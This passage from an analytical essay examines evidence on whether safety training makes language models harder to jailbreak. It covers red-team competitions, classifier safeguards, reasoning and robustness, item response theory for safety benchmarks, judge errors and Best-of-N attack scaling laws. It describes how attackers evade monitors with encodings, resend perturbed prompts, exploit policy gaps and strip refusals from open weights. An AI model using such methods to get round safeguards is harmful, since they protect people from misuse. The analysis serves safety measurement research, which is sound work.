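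AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but R² was only 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Greater capability can even help attackers, who can evade a weaker monitor by using a language or encoding that only the model understands. Wei and colleagues had earlier found something similar when GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read.

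A weak correlation with capability doesn't prove that effort is the cause, and a single science test is a crude measure of capability. Davies gives a more persuasive example from a single model. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. General capability can't explain this 30-fold difference, because the model was the same in both cases. The developer had put dedicated work into biology, which could explain it. Biology may also be easier to defend, since AISI suggests that a developer can block a subject more freely when it has few harmless uses.

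Protection varies just as widely between developers. Davies's team broke some companies' latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours, for the same category of request. Even within a single category, AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An attacker with the weights can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any filters. The developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded.

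### Training and the safeguards around it

AISI's seven-hour figure is for a whole system, including everything the developer had built around the model. AISI attributes the progress to several changes that companies made over the same period. Some were changes to training, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and others were outside the model, such as real-time monitors and faster fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. The figure doesn't separate their effects, so it is weak evidence about safety training in particular.

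Tests that switch the external safeguards on and off are more useful for this purpose. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Claude's safety training was the same in both conditions, so the classifiers account for the whole difference.

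OpenAI ran a similar comparison on a much harder task. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. An attempt succeeded if the model solved the task, which could take hundreds of steps, without the safeguards stopping it.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
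| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved almost as many tasks as the model was capable of solving. The refusals that OpenAI had trained into GPT-5.6 offered practically no protection against this attack, and nearly all the protection came from the external safeguards. But OpenAI had picked the strongest attack from a very large search, and the model's training may well have defeated many weaker ones. The 0% in the last row applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew about, and AISI's researchers were finding others for the same model.

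OpenAI's account of its recent releases fits this division of labour. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened the system around GPT-5.6, partly by adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output. Without external safeguards, the share of OpenAI's static cyber jailbreaks that the model resisted rose only from 57% for GPT-5.5 to 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share for high-risk biology jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 5.8%.

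After OpenAI put more work into training, Astra resisted 97.3% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks on the same tests, again without external safeguards. The smaller GPT-6 Sol resisted 85.8%. These are among the largest improvements any developer has reported from training alone, but the test exaggerates them because its prompts were aimed at earlier GPT models, which were bound to score badly. Jain and colleagues found that attacks that beat one model often fail on another, so even a model with no better training might have resisted many of these.

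The improvement is probably at least partly real, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers quite unlike those used in training. So for OpenAI's models, external safeguards seem to account for most of the increase in the effort an attack took up to the summer of 2026. Training seems to have made a large contribution of its own only with Astra.

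### Whether longer reasoning makes attacks harder

A model that reasons before it answers has more chance to detect that something is wrong. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (January 2025), tested whether this reasoning makes models harder to attack. The researchers attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of computation the models used for reasoning. They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

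In many of the experiments, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. This happened with arithmetic problems in which the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer, and with prompt injections planted in web pages. The attacker could partly compensate by using more resources, so the results fit the idea that successful attacks have come to require more of them.

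The main exceptions were requests for harmful help that exploited ambiguity in the rules. An attacker could keep rephrasing such a request until it fell into a gap in the policy, and more reasoning by the model did not prevent this. A model that thinks longer about an arithmetic problem is more likely to notice that an inserted instruction conflicts with the one right answer, but a borderline request has no such definite answer to check against. Zaremba and colleagues also described attacks on the reasoning itself, which make a model think less or think unproductively.

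*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but only if the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could read it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step is another chance to include something harmful. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance that at least one step does is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Companies can reduce this risk by hiding the raw reasoning from users.

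GPT-5.6 Sol also reasons before answering, but OpenAI's best jailbreak still worked on it when blocking was switched off. Reasoning makes some attacks harder, especially those that conflict with a clear task, but it has not made up for weak training against jailbreaks.

### What hours spent on biology say about other harms

The 40-fold figure comes from biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended categories. A developer could produce a figure like that by adding a narrow filter for one subject and changing nothing else. In Davies's example, the model that took five hours to break for biology took 10 minutes for other harms, the same time AISI's older model had lasted on biology. On this objection, the expert hours show where companies have spent money, but are weak evidence of whether safety training has reached the hard cases elsewhere.

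Supporters of the view that hard attacks now take more effort can answer that companies chose sensibly. Help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than most other harmful output, so making those attacks harder is worth more than spreading the same increase in difficulty over every category. The increase is also no longer confined to biology. GPT-5.5 resisted a team looking for cyber jailbreaks for six hours, and FAR.AI's toolkit failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on chemical, nuclear and explosive threats as well as biological and cyber ones. Astra's training also seems to have helped outside these specialist subjects. Without external safeguards, it resisted 94.7% of jailbreaks involving moderate violence, compared with 21.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although this comparison has the same bias in the choice of prompts.

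Davies reports that his team developed more sophisticated attack methods whenever defenders made progress. The seven hours this more practised team spent on the second model may therefore understate how much harder that model was to break. Even so, Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

The reply is weakest for categories in which harmful and harmless requests look alike. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but many have one to ask about medicines, locks or computer security, so extra refusals on those topics turn away legitimate users. This trade-off appears even in biology. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests,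 down from 99%. A developer that tried to protect every category as heavily as biology would probably see a larger drop in the share of harmless requests allowed. The hours measured for biology are therefore better read as what concentrated effort can achieve than as an estimate for fraud, harassment or forged doctor's notes.

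## The case that current tests cannot answer the question

Most of the evidence in the last two sections is the percentage of requests a model refused or of attacks that worked. A critic of current tests could accept these numbers and still deny that they show where safety training helped. A percentage scale can make equal gains look unequal. A test that nearly every model passes cannot show further gains, and a test that combines several behaviours can hide a change in one behind a change in another. Each of these faults can hide improvement on hard cases or make it appear where there is none.

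### One gain, three percentages

Exam designers need to separate how able a candidate is from how hard the questions were. Their standard tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on both. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to safety tests in June 2026, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues followed in August. Both teams treat a language model as the candidate, each prompt as an item and a safe response as a right answer. In the version they used, the probability of a safe response is

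P(safe) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's safety and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose θ equals *b* responds safely to the item half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input here, *a*(θ − *b*), is the log-odds of a safe response, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a safe response to that of an unsafe one.

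Suppose an employee can ask for the forged doctor's note plainly, inside a story, or with an elaborate pretext. All three requests have *a* = 1.5, and training raises the model's θ from 0 to 1. The request with the pretext has *b* = 3, so the log-odds rise from 1.5 × (0 − 3) = −4.5 to 1.5 × (1 − 3) = −3. The logistic function converts these to probabilities of about 1% and 5%.

| Request | Difficulty (*b*) | Safe before | Safe after | Gain in log-odds |
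|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −2 | 95% | 99% | 1.5 |
| Inside a story | 0 | 50% | 82% | 1.5 |
| With a pretext | 3 | 1% | 5% | 1.5 |

The odds of a safe response become about 4.5 times as high for every request. But anyone looking only at the percentages would conclude that training mostly fixed the story and did almost nothing about the pretext. A small test might not show even the 4-point gain. If testers sent 20 requests as hard as the last one, once before training and once after, they would get no safe response either time in about three tests out of ten.

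Percentages can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose training raised the log-odds by 1.5 for the plain request but only 0.5 for the story. The plain request would still go from 95% to 99%, while the story would go from 50% to 62%. The harder request would gain three times as many percentage points, but only a third as much in log-odds.

Nasr and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign and found that extra training cut the attack success rate from 35% to 5% under the static attack, but only from 100% to 96% under the adaptive one. The first drop divides the odds of a successful attack by about 10. The same division would lower a rate of 99.6% to 96%, and a test with a modest number of scenarios can easily record 99.6% as 100%. The training may therefore have helped just as much against the adaptive attack, measured in log-odds.

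### Tests that nearly every model passes

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a test as saturated when the best models' scores are close to the highest level observed on it and too close together to separate statistically. If the scores are equally close together but well below that level, the test is stagnant. The study covered 60 widely used benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 29 of them were highly or very highly saturated. Newer tests were only slightly better. The saturation rate was 42.9% for tests less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

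Safety tests have the same problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. Four of its datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well enough to analyse item by item.

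Item response theory can recover some of the lost detail. On one of the saturated datasets, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The small gap between scores of 95.7% and 99.9% is the difference between 43 failures and 1. However, estimates at the top of the scale depend on very few items. If a grader wrongly marked one more response as unsafe, the number of failures for the model that scored 99.9% would double.

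Spagliardi and colleagues mainly wanted to make testing cheaper. They used an adaptive procedure, which picks each new item based on the model's results so far. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six well-chosen items were enough to rank models almost as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.91. The procedure cut the cost by at least 80% on most of the other benchmarks, although on HarmBench random selection worked about as well.

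The saving could be used to test more hard cases, but the procedure tends not to select them. It selects items with a high value of *a*²P(1 − P), which measures how much a response reveals about the model's θ and is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. In the example above, the story reveals 23 times as much about the untrained model as the request with the pretext does. Selecting items this way makes sense for ranking models, but a shortened test will rarely include the prompts on which a model nearly always fails.

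Some of the hardest items never reach the analysis, because both teams first removed items on which the models' results varied little or not at all. Such items can't help to rank the models, but removing them excludes any item that every current model fails, along with those that every model passes. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that an item's difficulty holds only for the group of models they tested. A prompt that was hard for the models of 2024 may be easy for those of 2026, or the reverse.

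### Scores that mix different behaviours

A single θ makes sense only if a test measures one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this on their eight safety benchmarks, which contain 5,255 items. They estimated each model's θ separately on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could account for the differences between the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, and three explained 77%.

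The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A stricter model refuses more harmful requests but answers fewer harmless ones, so the average of the two kinds of benchmark can stay flat while a model becomes much stricter. Truthfulness had almost no relation to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the factors, so a gain in refusals is no evidence that a model has become more honest.

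The evidence for the third factor is weaker. It combines AdvBench with a benchmark of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues graded by searching responses for fixed phrases. That shared method may partly explain why the two group together. One of the statistical criteria also favoured two factors over three. But all the criteria ruled out a single factor, which is enough for the critic's argument.

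Even a real rise in θ may not mean better judgement. In another experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When they added the prompt to every item, estimated safety on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units without any retraining, more than the whole gain from training in the doctor's note example. A rise in θ on a refusal test therefore means little without a matching over-refusal score.

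Mixing can occur within one benchmark too. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate θ for each type predicted unseen results better than any model with one θ. Scores on the first two types correlated at 0.785, but neither correlated with the copyright scores above 0.603. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, and refusal training doesn't change that. If such items were among the hardest in a test, scores on the hardest items could stay flat after safety training for reasons that had little to do with dangerous requests.

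Other items may seem hard because they are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models had high failure rates without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. In item response theory, a prompt that most models answer gets a high *b* whether it is a difficult attack or a mislabeled harmless question. Better safety training should not reduce "failures" on the harmless questions.

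### Whether hard items lag behind the rest

The formula allows a fair test of whether hard items improve less than they should. If training only raises θ by an amount Δ, the log-odds of a safe response to each item should rise by *a*Δ. In the doctor's note example, the request with the pretext should go from 1% to 5% safe responses. If it stays at 1%, it is 1.5 log-odds units short of the prediction, which supports the claim that gains fall mainly on easy inputs. If it reaches 5%, training has helped the hard request as much as the easy one, even though the percentage is still low. The calculation has to include *a* because an item that separates models poorly should gain less at any difficulty.

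The standard way to check this is to test for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if two groups of equal overall ability (θ) have different chances of passing it. For example, a maths question about cricket scores might be harder for American pupils than for equally able British ones. For safety training, the groups would be models with and without the training. Comparing models with the same θ removes any general improvement and leaves the differences on particular items. If gains fall mainly on easy inputs, trained models should do better on the easy items and worse on the hard ones than untrained models with the same θ.

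One common version, the Mantel-Haenszel method, sorts models into bands of similar θ and compares the two groups inside each band. Suppose 6 of 10 older models in one band pass an item, but only 3 of 10 newer ones do. The odds of passing are 6 to 4 for the older models and 3 to 7 for the newer ones, so the older models' odds are 3.5 times as high, even though the two groups are about equally safe overall. The method combines all the bands into one ratio per item, and an item with a ratio far from 1 is suspect.

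Researchers already use differential item functioning (DIF) on language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared results on the same questions in English and in other languages. On a set of maths problems, an average of 48.3% of the items showed significant DIF. Across this set and a second one on general knowledge, the average shift in difficulty was enough to change a 50% pass rate by about 22 percentage points, but it would change a 1% pass rate by less than 3 points.

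Stewart and colleagues applied DIF to refusals on HarmBench. When they gave each model a single score (θ) for the whole benchmark, 13 of 398 items functioned differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When they scored the three types of request separately, only one item did. Most of the apparent differences between the developers may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one score, although Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores could also have hidden real differences.

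They also compared closed models with open ones. The closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average and the open ones 50.7%, but no item showed DIF. This is roughly what a common shift in θ would produce, with a large difference in safety spread across the items as the formula predicts. However, the strict threshold and small sample weaken this result. Under a looser threshold, 41 items showed DIF, when about 20 would be expected to by chance.

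No published study appears to have used DIF to compare successive versions of a safety-trained model. One obstacle is that DIF compares groups, and each version is a single test-taker. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models in each group. Researchers could form such groups by training many copies of open-weight models, some with extra safety training and some without. They could also draw many responses to each item from two versions of one model and compare the log-odds directly, but the hardest items would need a lot of sampling. If a model responds safely 1% of the time, even 64 responses would include no safe ones about half the time.

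Medical statisticians already have a model for this analysis. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applies it to 5,313 patients in 24 trials of antidepressants. The model gives each question on a depression scale its own treatment effect, which is the average effect plus a deviation, and estimates how these deviations correlate with how commonly patients report each symptom. The drugs helped on average, but the variation in effect between questions was almost as large as the average effect, mainly because the drugs did more for a group of core symptoms. If safety training were the treatment and prompts were the questions, a negative correlation between difficulty and treatment effect would mean that hard prompts had improved less than easy ones.

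Researchers should choose the hard items using one set of responses and measure progress with another. Otherwise some items will count as hard only because the old model failed them by chance, and scores on those items will seem to improve on a retest. Researchers must also know which model they are testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one commercial service's graded results changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark within two months, although the model's name stayed the same.

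### How graders distort rates near zero

Log-odds solve the problem with percentages only if the grades are right. A language model that acts as the grader, or judge, makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes change an attack success rate. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected result is

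measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When the true rate of harmful responses (α) is close to zero, the measured rate is close to the judge's false positive rate (FPR), and making the model safer barely changes it. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If training cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.1%. After training, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged responses are harmful.

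The same judge would spoil the fair test. The table repeats the doctor's note example, in which every request gains 1.5 in log-odds, and adds the results this judge would produce.

| Difficulty (*b*) | True safe rate | Safe rate according to the judge | Measured gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% to 99% | 91% to 94% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 50% to 82% | 53% to 79% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 11% to 14% | 0.28 |

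Grading errors alone now make the hardest request appear to have gained less than a quarter as much as the middle one. An analyst who ran a DIF study on these grades would wrongly conclude that training had helped less on hard requests. Training also appears to have helped less on easy requests, which might alert a careful analyst to the judge's errors.

One remedy is to add a floor to the formula, so that even the least safe model has some chance of a passing grade. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on all eight benchmarks, and by one standard criterion it improved the fit only on HarmBench. They suggest that the judge may have been lenient on some HarmBench items. Stewart and colleagues found that a floor helped when HarmBench had a single θ, but not when each type of request had its own. The apparent leniency may therefore be partly another effect of mixing behaviours.

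Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses from four open-weight models, mostly given under attack. Four widely used safety judges then graded a balanced selection of these responses and were, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged every labelled response, so the finding applies to doubtful cases and not to plain refusals. But doubtful cases determine the measured failure rate when true failures are rare. False alarms also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 200 attempts will produce at least one apparent success 87% of the time, even against a model that never fails.

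A judge's errors may also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true unsafe rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It still reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it overcounts unsafe responses from the first and undercounts them from the second. This could easily happen between successive models. OpenAI's newer training rewards partial, safe help where older models refused flatly, and a judge that developers checked on flat refusals may misclassify the newer responses.

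Testers can correct for these errors if people label a sample of the responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a sample to estimate how often the judge is right about each kind of response. But when the failure rate is near zero, a small error in that estimate can greatly change the result. If the judge's true false-alarm rate is 5% but the sample gives an estimate of 4.5%, the corrected failure rate of the safer model above would be 0.7% instead of 0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers need a reason to assume that one correction fits several models, and that even a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding more judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

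For very safe models, a simpler solution is to have people read every response that the judge flags. This removes false alarms, which are the main problem when the rate of harmful responses is near zero, but it doesn't catch harmful responses that the judge misses. On the hardest cases these misses matter most, so people would also have to check the responses that the judge passed.

### Failures as users meet them

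The obvious objection is that harm depends on how often the model helps, not on log-odds. If a model helps with the elaborate pretext 99% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, people who use that pretext still nearly always get their forged note. Calling this the same gain as a rise from 50% to 82% may be correct in the statistical model, but it would mislead an employer or a regulator.

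The reply is right about harm. If 10,000 people send each version of the request, training prevents about 3,200 harmful responses to the story but only about 360 to the request with the pretext. The contrast is sharper when attackers keep trying. The plain request takes about 21 attempts on average to succeed before training and 91 after it, while the request with the pretext nearly always works on the first attempt, both before and after. By either measure, a gain on the hardest requests that shows up only in log-odds offers almost no protection yet.

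Log-odds are more useful than percentages for predicting what further training will do. If each new model raised θ by another unit, the safe rate for the request with the pretext would go from 1% to 5%, 18%, 50% and then 82%. Anyone following the percentages would see little progress for two generations and then a sudden improvement. If training had never affected that kind of request, the rate would stay near 1%. After one generation the two cases differ by only 4 points, but the first calls for continuing with the same training and the second for finding a new method.

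That prediction depends on the steps in θ staying equal and on the logistic curve holding far from the middle, where there are few data to check it. The log-odds scale is a convention. A statistician could stretch θ at one end, change the curve to match and fit the same responses equally well, but gains that were equal on the old scale would no longer be equal. Any finding that hard items had kept pace would therefore depend on the chosen model, whereas a 95% failure rate describes what happens to a particular request.

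The percentages in published tests also don't measure how often a model fails in real use. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only when testers state which population of requests it describes, what counts as success and what the attacker can do. Few benchmarks are random samples of what people ask. HarmBench's designers chose to devote a quarter of its items to copyright, and that share doesn't reflect how often people request copyrighted text. To work out how much harm training prevents, a developer would need the failure rate at each level of difficulty and an estimate of how often real users send requests at that level.

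## What repeated attempts reveal

One try at a harmful request barely separates a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.1% of the time, since both will almost certainly refuse. Repeating the request can separate them. Suppose one wording of the request for a forged doctor's note succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and no attempt affects the next. The model refuses all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so the attack success rate after *N* attempts is

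ASR@N = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

The table shows what happens if training cuts *p* from 1% to 0.1%.

| Attempts (*N*) | ASR@N before, *p* = 1% | ASR@N after, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Training has moved the column down by one row, so the attacker still gets the same result but needs ten times as many attempts. A tester would see a difference of less than one percentage point with one attempt and no difference with 10,000. The gain is about 2.3 in log-odds in both tests, but it is visible only when the number of attempts is somewhere in between.

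### Why the average rises slowly

A benchmark score is an average over many prompts, and it does not follow this formula even if every prompt does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using data from Best-of-N jailbreaking. In this attack, a program resends a harmful request with random changes, such as scrambled letters, until one version works. The data covered 159 HarmBench prompts, with up to 10,000 attempts on each.

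For any single prompt, the chance of surviving *N* attempts fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts followed a power law instead:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ *a* × N^(−*b*).

When the ASR is close to 100%, the left side is nearly equal to the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides this share by the same number, 10^*b*. With *b* = 0.5, the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut the share by nine tenths.

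The weakest prompts give way first. After *N* attempts, the survivors are mostly prompts with a success probability below about 1/*N*, so the curve depends on how many prompts have a very small *p*. Schaeffer and colleagues made this exact. If the density of *p* across prompts is close to *C* × *p*^(*b*−1) near zero, then for large *N*

−log(ASR@N) ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × N^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and contributes only a constant. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this shape. The exponent *b* therefore describes the supply of resistant prompts. When *b* is small, a large share of prompts have success rates very close to zero, and the average climbs slowly.

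For text requests, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) calculated from these two fitted curves.

| Attempts per prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 3% |
| 100 | 69% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 55% |

Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. An attack succeeded on every prompt within the 10,000 attempts, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the average down.

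These exponents depend on success rates that are less certain than they would be if the program had made all 10,000 attempts on every prompt, because it stopped trying a prompt after its first success. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties. An exponent therefore describes a model together with a set of prompts and a method of attack, and exponents can be used to compare two models only if the prompts and the attack were the same.

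### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making thousands of attempts on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the results from a smaller test. The obvious method, estimating *p* for each prompt and putting it into the formula, can be misleading when every attempt in the smaller test fails. If 100 attempts on a prompt all fail, the estimate is zero, and the formula predicts that no further attempt will succeed. But if the prompt's true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail and less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do.

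Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole distribution of success rates at once. They assume that it is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N* this gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

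Here α plays the part of Schaeffer and colleagues' *b*. The most accurate version of the method starts from the measured ASR after *n* attempts and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 80% of prompts have produced a harmful response after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × √0.1, or about 94%.

Feng and colleagues tried three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two judges. From 100 attempts per prompt, they forecast the attack success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their largest error was about 6 points. They also predicted how many attempts an attacker would need. In one case, they forecast that attacks would succeed on 95% of prompts after 466 attempts, and it took 484. In another, they forecast 382, and it took 320.

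They also found that a test with few attempts can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the letters in a prompt succeeded less often on the first attempt than a language model trained to write text that defeats refusals. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of prompts, compared with 75.2% for the trained model, according to one of the judges. The ranking of two target models can also reverse if attack success rises faster with more attempts on one than on the other, so the model that looks safer after one attempt may be less safe after a thousand.

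### Training that shifts the curve and training that flattens it

An attack-strength curve plots attack success against the attacker's effort, measured here in attempts. Suppose the share of prompts for which all N attempts fail is *C* × N^(−α). Training can change the curve in two ways. If it cuts every prompt's success rate to a tenth of what it was, *C* rises and α stays the same. If it makes very resistant prompts more common, α falls.

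| | Attempts for 50% ASR | Attempts for 90% ASR | Attempts for 99% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| After, if every success rate falls to a tenth | 40 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| After, if α falls to 0.25 | 16 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

The middle row shows a shift, in which the attacker needs ten times as many attempts at every point. An equal gain in log-odds on every prompt would produce this shift when success rates are small.

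In the bottom row the slope has changed, and an attacker needs 10,000 times as many attempts as before to succeed on 99% of the prompts. Nearly all of that increase comes from prompts that were already resistant. The half of the prompts on which attacks succeed soonest are the hard cases for the model, and they are less well protected than in the middle row, taking 16 attempts instead of 40.

A flatter curve can therefore support two of the readings at once. Attacks on the full set of prompts now require far more attempts, and the gains have gone mainly to inputs that were already easy for the model. The left end of the curve, where attacks succeed after few attempts, is more informative about the hard cases than the number of attempts needed for a 99% ASR, which is a very poor measure of them.

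Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

Even complete curves from before and after training show only how success rates are distributed, without identifying the prompts. Training might improve the model's response to the request for a doctor's note set inside a story and weaken its response to one written as a form to fill in. If the two prompts swapped success rates, the curve would not change. Detecting the swap would require comparing results for the same prompts before and after training.

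### Doubts about a fixed exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve only looks like a power law because too short a stretch of it has been examined. Biroli describes each prompt by a barrier, the negative natural logarithm of its average success rate. A barrier of 0.7 means a success rate of about 50%, 4.6 means 1%, and 6.9 means 0.1%. In the underlying model, which comes from the physics of glass, a harmful reply has to cross the barrier, and each random change to the prompt makes crossing easier or harder.

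In this model, barriers follow a normal distribution across prompts, so extremely resistant prompts are too rare to produce a power law. The prompts that have resisted every attempt so far run out faster and faster, and the exponent keeps rising as attempts increase.

Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model, which requires open weights. Biroli ran 10,000 noisy versions of every prompt on each of two small Qwen models from Alibaba. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, with no sign of settling. Biroli then fitted the barrier model to at most 100 noisy versions of each prompt and forecast the results out to 10,000. The forecast share of survivors was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model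 and 1.9 on the other.

The two methods disagree less than this suggests. On the smaller Qwen model they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and Feng and colleagues made most of their forecasts for 1,000 attempts or fewer. A power law seems good enough for forecasting ten times further than the data, but at a hundred times further it becomes unreliable and makes the model look safer than it is. If the exponent rises, an attacker will need fewer attempts than the power law predicts, and the 100 million in the table above could be a large overestimate.

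The far end of the curve has another weakness, because a benchmark contains a limited number of prompts. Once only one prompt remains unbroken, the average follows that prompt's own exponential decline. Biroli believes this explains why some researchers have seen a power law turn into something faster. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports such a change, from slow polynomial growth to exponential growth, and attributes it to prompt injection. Biroli did not test prompt injection, so the disagreement is still open.

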